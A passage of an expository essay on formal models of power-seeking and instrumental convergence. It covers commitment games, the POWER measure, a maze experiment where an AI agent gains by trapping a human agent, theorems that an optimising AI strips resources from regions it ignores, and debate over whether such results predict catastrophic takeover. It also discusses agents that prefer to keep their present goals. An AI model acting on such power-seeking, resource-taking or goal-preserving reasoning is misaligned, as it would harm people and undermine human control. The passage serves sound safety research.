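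The opponent concedes once the extra loss exceeds about 5.9. A commander who adds a smaller loss by burning only part of the bridge would have done better to leave it alone. If the odds respond less sharply, with a parameter of 1 or below, neither side ever prefers to concede, and burning the bridge never benefits the commander.

Leaving the enemy a way out is safer. When one side reduces what the enemy would lose in defeat, the enemy has less reason to fight hard, so both sides' expected payoffs rise while they are still fighting. Schelling credits the Greek commander Xenophon with understanding both tactics. Xenophon placed his own soldiers against an impassable ravine to deter an attack, but left the enemy an escape route when he had to charge a hill.

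### Fixed rivals and rivals that respond

Measures built for one agent can include a rival by treating its behaviour as part of the environment, where it affects the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Burning the bridge then looks like a disaster if the modeller assumes the rival always invades, but like an irreversible gain, much like crossing the pass, if the modeller assumes the rival stays away from burned bridges. This works as long as the modeller already knows how the rival will respond.

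*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), by Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, extends POWER to games in which each player has a goal drawn at random and a strategy, meaning a rule that says how to act given that goal. A player's POWER is the reward it could expect from its best reply while everyone else keeps to their strategies, averaged over its possible goals:

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[ max over a of E( rᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) ) ]

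Here σ is the full set of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is everyone's strategies except player i's, a is player i's action, and rᵢ is player i's reward. The outer average is over player i's goals, and the inner average is over what the others might want and do.

Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it exactly when the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one point goes to the first player if the coins match and to the second if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player can win by still showing heads and the second can win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than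 half a point, so the sum is 1. As players improve, they lose the chance to profit from each other's mistakes, so Stavrianos expects POWER to become scarcer.

This definition alone can't measure the benefit of a commitment, because it holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player looks for its best reply. To measure the effect of burning the bridge, one has to compare the agent's POWER in an equilibrium with the bridge and an equilibrium without it. But a game may have several equilibria. If the bridge stands and both sides have to choose at once, the rival invades and the agent withdraws in one equilibrium, while in another the agent prepares to fight and the rival stays away. The agent's POWER differs between them.

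In a two-player constant-sum game, losing an action can't improve an agent's equilibrium payoff, because if retreating would make the rival better off, it would make the agent worse off by the same amount. Burning the bridge works because both sides want to avoid ruin. A shared interest also makes promises valuable. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which lets it borrow because lenders know they could take it to court.

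Most games fall between pure conflict and pure agreement. *how often does taking away options help* describes a simulation that found the equilibria of small two-player games with random payoffs, deleted one of the first player's options and found the equilibria again. Losing an option helped the first player in some games, usually less than a third, and helped the second player in about half. If the second player's behaviour had been fixed, losing an option would never have helped the first player. The simulation didn't let the first player choose which option to lose, so it probably understates how often commitment would be useful.

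### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured POWER in a maze with 31 cells and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random goals in a fixed environment. They then froze those policies and let the AI agent learn its best response to each one. They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison. The two agents' goals were statistically independent.

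They computed both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between the two values. A negative correlation means that positions which favour one agent tend to be bad for the other. They then repeated the calculation with a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so each could block the other.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when agents can block each other |
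|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

So the agents' interests conflicted over position even though their goals were unrelated. For short-sighted agents, blocking reduced the conflict slightly, because both had less POWER when next to each other and so favoured keeping apart. For far-sighted agents, blocking increased the conflict. The AI agent's POWER was highest when the human agent was in a dead-end corridor and the AI agent was two steps from being able to trap it there. Harris and Suo noticed that evidence of this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

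An agent that traps another gains by physically restricting it, whereas burning a bridge leaves the rival free to invade and changes only its incentive to do so. Trapping still resembles commitment, since an agent that guards a corridor gives up going elsewhere. The experiment couldn't show an agent persuading another to back down by making a new commitment, because the human agent had finished learning before the AI agent began. A frozen policy can respond to a burned bridge only if it already includes a response to one.

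### A threat depends on the agent's actual goal

Suppose the agent leaves the bridge standing and only announces that it will fight. In Schelling's analysis, this kind of threat is hard to make credible because whoever makes it would not want to carry it out once it had failed. The rival therefore needs to know what this particular agent wants, which POWER doesn't measure because it averages over goals.

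With independent rewards, the ruin has a higher reward than all four home places for one goal in five. An agent with such a goal would fight, so a rival that knew the goal would stay away and the agent wouldn't need to burn the bridge. For the other four goals in five, the agent would withdraw, so its threat to fight would be empty. Against a rival that knows the agent's goal, average POWER is 0.849 with the bridge standing and 0.900 with it burned.

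The average covers large differences between goals. Burning the bridge helps the agent for 51 per cent of goals, because the agent would otherwise have to withdraw from the place it most wants. It makes no difference for 18 per cent, because the rival would have stayed away anyway and the agent has no use for home. For the other 31 per cent, burning the bridge is a mistake because the best place is at home. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about power in general: ranking an agent's options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing something substantial about its final goals.

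When an agent burns the bridge it could have retreated across, the commitment is easier to score than a threat, because the agent then has to fight whatever its goal is. A rival that knows the bridge is gone can predict this without knowing what the agent wants. But whether burning the bridge was worthwhile still depends on the agent's goal.

### When the rival can't see clearly

The game so far assumes that the rival sees the bridge perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the advantage of making it.

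The bridge game shows why. Suppose the rival's scouts report the bridge's condition correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the rival is sure that the agent will burn the bridge, it will dismiss any report of a standing bridge as a mistake and stay away. But then the agent would do better to leave the bridge alone and keep all thirteen places, so the rival can't be sure that the agent will burn it. If the rival is instead sure that the agent will keep the bridge, it will dismiss reports of a fire and invade. Burning the bridge would then leave the agent with only the ruin, so it keeps the bridge. This second case is the only equilibrium in which neither side acts at random, and it gives the agent a POWER of 0.833, the same as if it could not commit itself.

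Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. When the noise is small, his game always has another equilibrium in which some choices are random and the result is nearly the same as under perfect observation.

The bridge game also has such an equilibrium. If the POWER figures are the agent's payoffs, and the rival gains as much from a withdrawal as it loses in a ruin, the agent burns the bridge 99 per cent of the time. The rival always believes reports of a burned bridge, and invades after about 32 per cent of reports of a standing one. A report of a standing bridge is equally likely to be true or false, so the rival is indifferent between invading and staying out. The agent's average payoff is 0.899, almost the full 0.900.

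Both equilibria exist, so the theory has to explain which one players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection method that picks the one close to the outcome under perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that in games with more players, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when the noise is small, except for special combinations of payoffs.

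Laboratory evidence also counts against the pessimistic prediction. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to Bagwell's, each with a different quality of signal. Experienced players' behaviour didn't support his result.

A rival may also have to pay to observe the first move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small fee leaves the players with the same payoffs as if nobody could see the move. A rival that is already sure what the agent will do won't pay for scouts, and an agent that expects no scouts has no reason to burn its bridge. Commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, because their moves are then harder to predict. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment can also keep its full value when the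 second player chooses how precise a signal to buy. Together, these results make perfect visibility less important than Bagwell's theorem suggests, but commitment still needs a rival that looks and takes some account of what it sees.

### Committing before the facts are known

A commitment that changes what a rival does may still turn out to be the wrong one. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) studies the trade-off between commitment and flexibility in markets with only a few firms.

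Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price equals a demand level minus their total output. When demand is known to be 120, a firm that visibly commits to making 60 units leads its rival to make only 30, and earns 1,800. If both firms choose at the same time, each makes 40 and earns 1,600, so commitment is worth 200.

Now suppose demand will be either 60 or 180, with equal chance. A firm that commits to 60 units before finding out earns nothing if demand is low and 3,600 if it is high, so it still averages 1,800. If both firms wait until they know demand, each earns 400 or 3,600, an average of 2,000, so waiting is better by 200. The two plans break even when demand can be about 42 above or below its average of 120. With smaller swings, committing earns more because influencing the rival is worth more than the information.

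### When both sides commit

Schelling also considers what happens when both sides can bind themselves. If they negotiate by letter, the buyer may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding demand for $19,000 is already in the post. Neither can now give way, and the sale fails even though many prices would have suited both.

Suppose a buyer and a seller would split a gain of $4,000 equally if neither committed. If only one commits, that side gets $3,000 and the other gets $1,000. If both commit, the sale fails and they get nothing. When neither can see what the other has done, each commits half the time in the equilibrium where both behave alike. A quarter of sales then fail, and each side averages $1,500, which is $500 less than if nobody could commit.

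The risk of deadlock may discourage people from committing. Once they are deadlocked, both sides want to escape, but Schelling points out that different ways of undoing a commitment lead to different outcomes, so the sides may be unable to agree on which to use. An army that has burned its bridge can't even offer to withdraw.

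## Consuming resources in a formal model of instrumental convergence

Burning a bridge helps an army only if a rival responds. An agent with no rivals can also gain by destroying things if it gets something useful out of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model such an agent and prove when it will take resources from places it doesn't care about. They wanted to examine the claim that a powerful AI system with no interest in people would leave them alone. Thorstad notes that this theorem, unlike most theorems about power-seeking, doesn't build on Turner and colleagues' model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no random goals and no discount rate.

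### A universe of separate regions

The universe in this model consists of regions, each with its own state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, though halting needs none. An action changes the state of its own region and returns some resources to the agent, possibly more or less than it put in. Resources can be machines or techniques as well as energy, because the model represents them only by the actions they make possible.

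The agent values only the state of the universe when it stops, and it values each region separately:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ is the value the agent assigns to that state. The agent knows what every action will do and follows a plan with the highest possible U. It is *indifferent* to a region if it values all the region's states equally. Its only reason to act in such a region is to get resources for use elsewhere.

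### Cheap lunches and free lunches

A *null* action returns nothing beyond what the agent put in. An action *preserves resources* if the agent gets back at least everything it put in. This condition covers only the agent's own resources, not the state of the region, so cutting down a forest preserves resources as long as the agent still has its saw.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action yields something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

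Theorem 1 applies when the agent is indifferent to a region and some optimal plan leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch there. In that case, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region, though other optimal plans may leave it alone.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal plan takes resources from the ignored region. Let u be the most utility the agent could achieve in the other regions without any resources from the ignored one. The condition is that a cheap lunch in the ignored region would supply a plan worth more than u elsewhere. Suppose a plan takes nothing from the ignored region. The agent could carry out the rest of that plan without the ignored region, so the rest is worth at most u. The plan with the cheap lunch is worth more than u elsewhere, and the ignored region adds the same amount to both totals whatever happens to it, so the plan that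 takes nothing can't be optimal.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. The conclusion still holds when the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

None of the theorems determines how much the agent takes or whether the region can recover, so picking a tree's fruit and felling the tree both count as taking resources. Suppose a tree yields one unit a year if the agent picks its fruit, or five units once if felled. An agent that needs as many units as possible spares the tree only while that increases its total. With twenty yearly harvests left before it has to spend what it has gathered, it picks fruit nineteen times and fells the tree at the twentieth, for a total of 24 units.

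### Burning bits for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a *Bit Universe*. Every region has m bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disordered). In each region, the agent can burn one bit per step, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also flip one bit between 0 and 1, which uses one unit of energy. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s at the end.

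Suppose one region has zero weight, and the others have positive weights and contain at least m zeros. Then every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the ignored region. To prove this, suppose a plan leaves two of them unburned. If a 0 remains in a valued region, the agent could burn one leftover bit and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1.

If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one valued bit, because the ignored region supplied at most m − 2 units of energy and flipping all the zeros would have taken at least m. It could have burned a leftover bit instead and, if the valued bit it spared was a 0, burned the other leftover bit to flip it. The plan could be improved in either case, so it wasn't optimal.

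A single ignored bit can survive when two plans tie. With one ignored bit and two equally weighted zeros, the agent can burn the ignored bit to flip a zero, or burn one zero to flip the other. Both plans end with one valued 1.

The condition on the number of zeros also matters. If the ignored region has 100 bits and there are only three zeros elsewhere, the agent needs three units of energy and does not have to burn the other 97 bits.

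The agent may also burn resources in a region it cares about. Suppose a low-weight region has a 1 and a high-weight region has a 0. The agent burns the 1 to flip the 0. If we add a 0 in a region of middling weight, the agent burns that instead, although it cares more about that region than about the one it spares. Burning the added 0 loses no utility, because a 0 contributes none as it stands.

### One ignored bit and one valued bit

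The smallest case has two regions with one bit each. The ignored bit is 1, the valued bit is 0, and the agent has no energy. With the ignored bit written first, the starting configuration is 10. The best plan is to burn the ignored bit, giving X0, and then flip the valued bit, giving X1.

If we leave energy out of the state, the agent can reach six configurations from the start: 10, X0, 1X, X1, 0X and XX. After burning the ignored bit, it can reach only X0, X1 and XX. Over two or more steps, the optimal first move therefore reduces endpoint empowerment, here the logarithm of the number of reachable configurations, by

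log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit

An agent that maximised endpoint empowerment at this horizon would never burn anything, just as the traveller who maximised it never used the fuel. Burning also lowers POWER, from 6/7 to 3/4, when the six configurations have independent rewards and γ is near 1. Theorem 2 still requires the burn, because the valued bit can't become a 1 without it.

The exact figure depends on how we describe the state. If the state includes the remaining energy, the number of states reachable over three or more steps falls from seven to four, a loss of 0.81 bits.

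### Acquiring resources and spending them

Burning the ignored bit gives the agent energy but also destroys something it could have used in other ways. To separate these effects, suppose the agent instead finds a unit of energy at the start. The configuration counts in the table again leave out energy.

| Position | Energy held | Configurations within reach | Endpoint empowerment, two or more steps |
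|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10) | 0 | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| After burning the ignored bit (X0) | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| After then flipping the valued bit (X1) | 0 | 2 | 1.00 bit |
| Start with a found unit (10) | 1 | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| After spending the found unit on the valued bit (11) | 0 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

Finding energy lets the agent reach 11 and 00, and using it leaves the agent with six configurations again. In general, extra resources can't reduce the set of feasible plans, because the agent can leave them unused. Using them up rules out any later plan that needed them. But the agent in the Bit Universe has to use its energy, because any left over at the end has no value to it.

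The found unit also shows how Theorems 1 and 2 differ. With it, the agent can set the valued bit to 1 without changing the ignored one. Burning the ignored bit is still a free lunch, so some optimal plans include it, but others don't.

Tarsney makes a similar point about resources in general. If all-purpose resources such as money or energy made an agent better at bringing about whatever it wants, almost any agent would prefer to have them. But Tarsney considers this an idealisation, since most real choices rule out some outcomes that other choices leave open. In the two-bit case, burning the ignored bit for energy rules out three configurations.

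Theorems 1 to 3 predict that agents will take resources and use them, and they give no value to being able to restore what was there before. They don't cover every irreversible gain, though. Crossing the pass uses up the traveller's fuel, so it isn't a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend cheap lunches to include investments such as solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later. But their formal definition requires every action to return what it used, and building a panel does not. An agent in their model would still make the investment if it led to a better final state, but that follows from the agent being an optimiser, not from the theorems.

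### What would make the agent hold back

Because only the final state counts, the agent has no reason to hurry. If it has 1,000 steps, it can do nothing for 998, burn the ignored bit and then flip the valued one. All six configurations would stay open for almost the whole time. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) restates the model with utility added up over every step. In that version, the agent would burn the ignored bit immediately, because each step of delay means one fewer step with the valued bit at 1. Omohundro similarly predicts that systems will work quickly to improve their efficiency, because an early improvement brings benefits for longer.

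Uncertainty about the goal can give the agent a reason to wait, as it does for the traveller, if news that could change its choice will arrive at least two steps before the end. An agent that is unsure whether its plan has worked has a reason to use resources instead. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that they meet the specification. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do.

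This weakens one proposed remedy. Thorstad suggests that a bounded utility function, which limits how much the agent can gain, would make stripping one region for the sake of another less attractive. Suppose only the first three valued 1s count. The agent then needs at most three units of energy and has no reason to burn more, but it also has no reason not to, and any doubt about whether the three bits are set would give it a use for extra energy.

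Thorstad also objects that designers choose the weights, so they could give a large weight to the region where people live. Resources would then flow into that region from elsewhere. But the agent still wouldn't leave the region alone. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent would set many of the region's bits to 1 and burn the rest, since a bit left at 0 is worth nothing to it.

The agent has a stronger reason for restraint if the value of one region depends on the state of another. If, for example, a 1 in the valued region counts only while the ignored bit is still ordered, burning that bit would destroy the value that the energy was meant to create, so the agent would leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that fully independent regions are unrealistic, because real physics has no such boundaries. But dependence gives the agent a reason to spare only what the valued region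 needs.

Rivals mostly give the agent a reason to take resources sooner. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of burning the ignored bit at each step, an agent that waits 100 steps has a 37 per cent chance of finding it unburned. The agent should therefore burn the bit early, though it can store the energy and decide later how to use it. A rival that could retaliate or offer something in exchange might change this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that their agent would trade only as long as it gained more by trading than by taking the resources by force or other means.

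The agent would also leave the resources alone if it would lose more than it gained by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely on Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living things. Burning those living things would therefore yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. An agent with a long future would get most of its energy from sunlight, but this alone wouldn't stop it from burning the living things too.

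Finally, burning one bit in the Bit Universe always allows one flip. If a resource could do more later, the agent would have a reason to acquire it now and use it later. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilisations may be doing this. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature, so a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing. It would expand to secure raw materials and then lie dormant. The temperature stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, so the civilisation, unlike the traveller who never burns the fuel, has a time to stop waiting. This avoids what Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

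Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation can erase bits by using up order as well as energy. It can do this as long as some matter is hotter than other matter. One bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature, the same fixed rate as in the Bit Universe. Waiting for the universe to cool therefore brings no gain until the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all such temperature differences. The two groups disagree about when to use resources, but both expect such a civilisation to acquire as many as it can.

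## Choices, chance and power when goals are random

Benson-Tilsen and Soares could prove that their agent burns the ignored bit because they knew exactly what it valued. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can treat that goal as a random draw, as Turner and colleagues did with rewards attached to states. Gallow and Tarsney drop the discounted state rewards and use ordinary decision theory, so they can study how random goals affect choices involving gambles. Both find that random goals favour some kinds of choice, but neither finds a preference for reversible moves.

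### Desires drawn at random

Gallow starts with a list of *worlds*, which are all the ways things could turn out as far as the agent knows. A number D(W) measures how well world W satisfies the agent's desires. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest total. Gallow calls desires *sampled randomly* if the observer expects every world to satisfy the agent equally well, thinks a surplus over that average is as likely as an equal shortfall, and learns nothing about one world's value from another's.

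Under these conditions, an agent facing a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, whatever the acts do. For example, it is as likely to prefer pouring away a can of fuel as keeping it.

Even if an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, some acts can still be more likely than others to be best. Suppose an agent can take any of three prizes, or a ticket that gives it one of the three with equal chance. If it cares only about which prize it ends up with, the ticket is worth the average of the three and can never beat the best of them. Gallow calls this a *small-world* decision, because the same world can follow from different acts. In a *grand-world* decision, each world also includes what the agent chose, so an agent might like the ticket best because it enjoys the surprise.

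In a grand world, every act is the single best one under some desires. With n acts and random desires, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is at least one in four when there are three acts. Gallow thinks real decisions are grand-world ones. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to pause to seize more matter for the job.

### Why gambles seldom come out best

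Now suppose that each world's value is an independent draw from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Expected utility is then a weighted sum of independent draws, and its variance is

Var[EU(A)] = σ² × Σ P_A(W)²

This variance measures the observer's uncertainty about how much the agent will like the act. It equals σ² for an act with one certain result, σ²/2 for a coin toss between two results, and σ²/k for k equally likely results. Averaging over several results lets good and bad ones cancel, so a gamble's value tends to be near the middle of the range. An act with a certain result has an extreme value more often, so it is more likely to be the best or the worst of several acts.

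The effect is modest when the gambles are simple. If one act has a certain result and two others are coin tosses, the act with the certain result is best for 37 per cent of random desires, and each coin toss is best for 32 per cent.

An act can be best for far fewer random desires when its outcome is left to chance than when the person can choose it. Suppose a traveller must settle somewhere for good today, either in one of four home places or across a pass, where the wind will carry them to one of nine far places at random. Crossing is best for only about 9 per cent of random desires. If the traveller could choose the far place, crossing would be best for 69 per cent.

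Gallow doubts that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind can't easily predict what it will choose afterwards, so enhancing its cognition may leave more to chance than leaving it unchanged.

### Waiting for a prize and playing Russian roulette

An agent with random desires is also more likely to choose acts that lead to more choices later. In Gallow's *Take or Wait*, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the agent likes the first one best only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten. A resolute agent usually waits because nine of its ten plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated agent usually waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

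Waiting is less cautious than it sounds, because each wait permanently gives up a prize. Both moves on the first day are irreversible, and an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer the one that leaves more prizes available.

The same reasoning favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between two outcomes, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose one of them. Keeping its desires leaves two possible worlds open, while changing them leaves only one, so an agent with random desires will prefer to keep them two times in three. The agent has no reason to commit itself here, because there is no rival or predictor it could influence by changing.

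Gallow's Russian roulette case separates this bias from self-preservation. In each round, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. This gives eleven plans, ten of which begin by playing. Gallow concludes that a resolute agent would probably play if its random desires made every plan equally likely, and that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option somewhat more often.

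The plans that begin by playing also leave more to chance, which counts against them. In an online exchange about a draft of the paper, Gallow described these as competing biases and admitted not knowing which would be stronger in a particular decision. For roulette, one can calculate the answer by giving every possible ending its own independent value from the same bell curve. An agent with random desires then prefers playing 50 per cent of the time with only one round, 64 per cent with up to two, and about three quarters of the time with many. The bias towards later choices is therefore stronger than the bias against chance, but by less than the number of plans suggests.

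The odds for a single round are even because the model treats death as just another world that the agent might like or dislike. The extra bias towards playing depends on the doubtful assumption that an agent's feelings about dying in the second round are independent of its feelings about dying in the first. If the agent cares only whether it ends up alive, half of random desires favour the safe option, however many rounds there are. The case is therefore weak evidence about how any real agent would treat a revolver, though it does show that a bias towards possible choices is not the same as a bias towards safety.

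### Crossing the pass with random desires

The two-region example involves no chance, so in a grand world each complete course of moves has its own independent value. The share of desires that favour crossing first equals the share of courses that begin with crossing, just as it does when rewards are assigned to whole courses.

| Steps available | Lasting version | Expiring version |
|---|---|---|
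| Two | 31% | 36% |
| Three | 41% | 56% |
| Five | 52% | 86% |
| Ten | 55% | Nearly 100% |

There are four ways to begin at home and only one way to cross, which favors home when few steps are left. With more steps, the far region's greater variety outweighs this advantage, though in the lasting version the share levels off at five ninths.

If the traveller cares only about where it ends up, it faces a small-world decision. In the expiring version, crossing is then best for nine out of thirteen desires whenever at least two steps remain. In the lasting version with three or more steps left, a traveller that wants a far place loses nothing by crossing on the next step instead of this one. Gallow's approach predicts that such a traveller will eventually cross, but not when.

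### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents tend to seek power. In his model, an agent moves through a *decision tree*, a branching diagram in which some forks are choices and others are chance events. Each branch ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. A strategy produces a *lottery*, which gives each outcome a probability. In this model, an agent has more power when it can produce a wider set of lotteries from its position.

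Tarsney assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. Tarsney assumes that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged, that any range of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. The values of different outcomes don't have to be independent. Tarsney then compares positions in four ways.

| Relation | Position A has more power than B if | When choosing between them, an agent with random goals is |
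|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B does, and others | Likelier to choose A |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and others | At least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies strictly inside A's set | Likelier to choose A |

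Interiority makes it certain that the agent gains, because the agent could take B's best lottery and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Inclusion alone does not, because the extra lotteries may be useless to the agent. Interiority is the relation behind Tarsney's idealised point that almost any agent would want all-purpose resources.

Permuted inclusion can give a path more power without making agents more likely to take it, as Tarsney's counterexample shows. One path leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first path's lottery into one of the second path's two, so the second path has more power. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 take the first path and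 agents with the opposite preference take the second, so when goals are random, each path is equally likely to be taken. The extra lottery doesn't change this because it helps only agents that would have taken the second path anyway.

Gallow warned that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that the results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they still have implications for behaviour. An agent that cares about anything will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position with more power in the interiority sense. Inclusion also covers free information, since an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't.

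### Moves that close some lotteries and open others

In the lasting version, if the outcomes are the thirteen places where the traveller might finish and plenty of time remains, a traveller at home can still produce any lottery over all thirteen, but one at the entry can produce only lotteries over the nine far places. Home therefore has more power by inclusion, and an agent with random goals is more likely to stay. If no two places tie and the traveller tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it stays 65 per cent of the time, because four goals in thirteen require it to stay and the other nine leave it indifferent between crossing now and later.

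In the expiring version, staying leaves four places and crossing leaves nine different ones. Neither set of lotteries includes the other, so inclusion can't rank them. The same is true of any irreversible gain that closes some lotteries and opens others. Permuted inclusion applies, because the nine far places contain a relabelled copy of the four at home, but it shows only that crossing is at least as likely as staying. Counting places, as before, gives the more precise figure of nine goals in thirteen.

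Neither of the two interiority relations can favour crossing in either version. After crossing, no strategy gives the traveller any probability of reaching a home place. Every lottery it can produce therefore lies on the outer edge of the space of lotteries, and a set confined to that edge has no interior. For the same reason, these relations can't favour any move that makes an outcome impossible. Inclusion can favour such a move, but only over an alternative that also rules out every outcome the move rules out, as death does.

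How we describe the outcomes matters as much here as it did for Gallow. If each outcome records the route taken, two branches never share an outcome, and inclusion can't rank them. Tarsney's argument that survival increases power relies on a coarser description. It assumes that a living agent could, by doing nothing, produce the same lottery as a dead one.

### Why no single ranking predicts every choice

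Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all decision trees can predict the more likely choice for every random distribution of goals that meets his conditions. The proof uses two positions that appeal to different kinds of agent. With thirteen places, they work like this:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one place and then lands at random in one of the other twelve.
- In the second, it can raise the chance of one place to one in five, and each of the others has a chance of one in fifteen.

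An agent that likes every place but one prefers the first position, where it can be sure of avoiding the bad place. In the second, it has a one-in-fifteen chance of landing there. An agent that likes only one place prefers the second position, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of success instead of 8 per cent. An observer who doesn't know how many places agents tend to like can't say which position most of them would choose.

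This limits any score that gives every position a number, as empowerment does. Such a score ranks every pair of positions, so it must mispredict which choice is more likely under some symmetric distribution of goals. POWER avoids the problem only because its definition assumes a particular distribution, and a different one may reverse its ranking.

Tarsney thinks prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position offers more lotteries, so every agent in the model likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, and finds nearly absolute power nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects the results to be much less predictive in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off options such as a quiet private life.

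By this definition, the traveller at home with lasting fuel already has absolute power over the thirteen places. It loses that power by crossing, which most goals eventually require. So the theory predicts fairly strongly that agents will want such a position, but it is a poor guide to whether they will keep it. An agent can also have absolute power without taking anything from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each has absolute power over the toppings because the others would go along with any suggestion.

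### From useful options to likely behaviour

Thorstad accepts that options and resources can be useful but denies that the theorems show what artificial agents will do. He makes this point most clearly in a 2026 paper, which separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The first two, *Goal Realization* and *Goal Pursuit*, follow Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what agents would pursue. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that many agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

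Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorems fall well short of it because they mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

His main objection to counting rearranged goals is that an agent acts on the goal it has. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those numbers would make a crime the best choice. That is no reason to expect a crime, because the person's upbringing and capacity to learn shaped their values, which weren't assigned at random. The same applies to an agent whose training makes some goals much more likely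 than others.

In the earlier working paper, Thorstad adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose goals. He also thinks the theorems describe implausible agents, which are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the moral reasons against doing so.

Defenders can reply that the counts are meant to describe an observer's ignorance, not a particular agent's psychology. On that reading, Thorstad's example gives the observer extra information, which the observer should use. Tarsney does not claim that real agents' goals are random, and he grants that those goals may turn out to make agents avoid power. But he says that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry. He adds that if an agent might have an aversion to seeking power in itself, an observer who knows nothing should think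 an attraction to it equally likely. By the same reasoning, the observer should think a traveller with a rule against irreversible moves no more likely than one with a taste for them.

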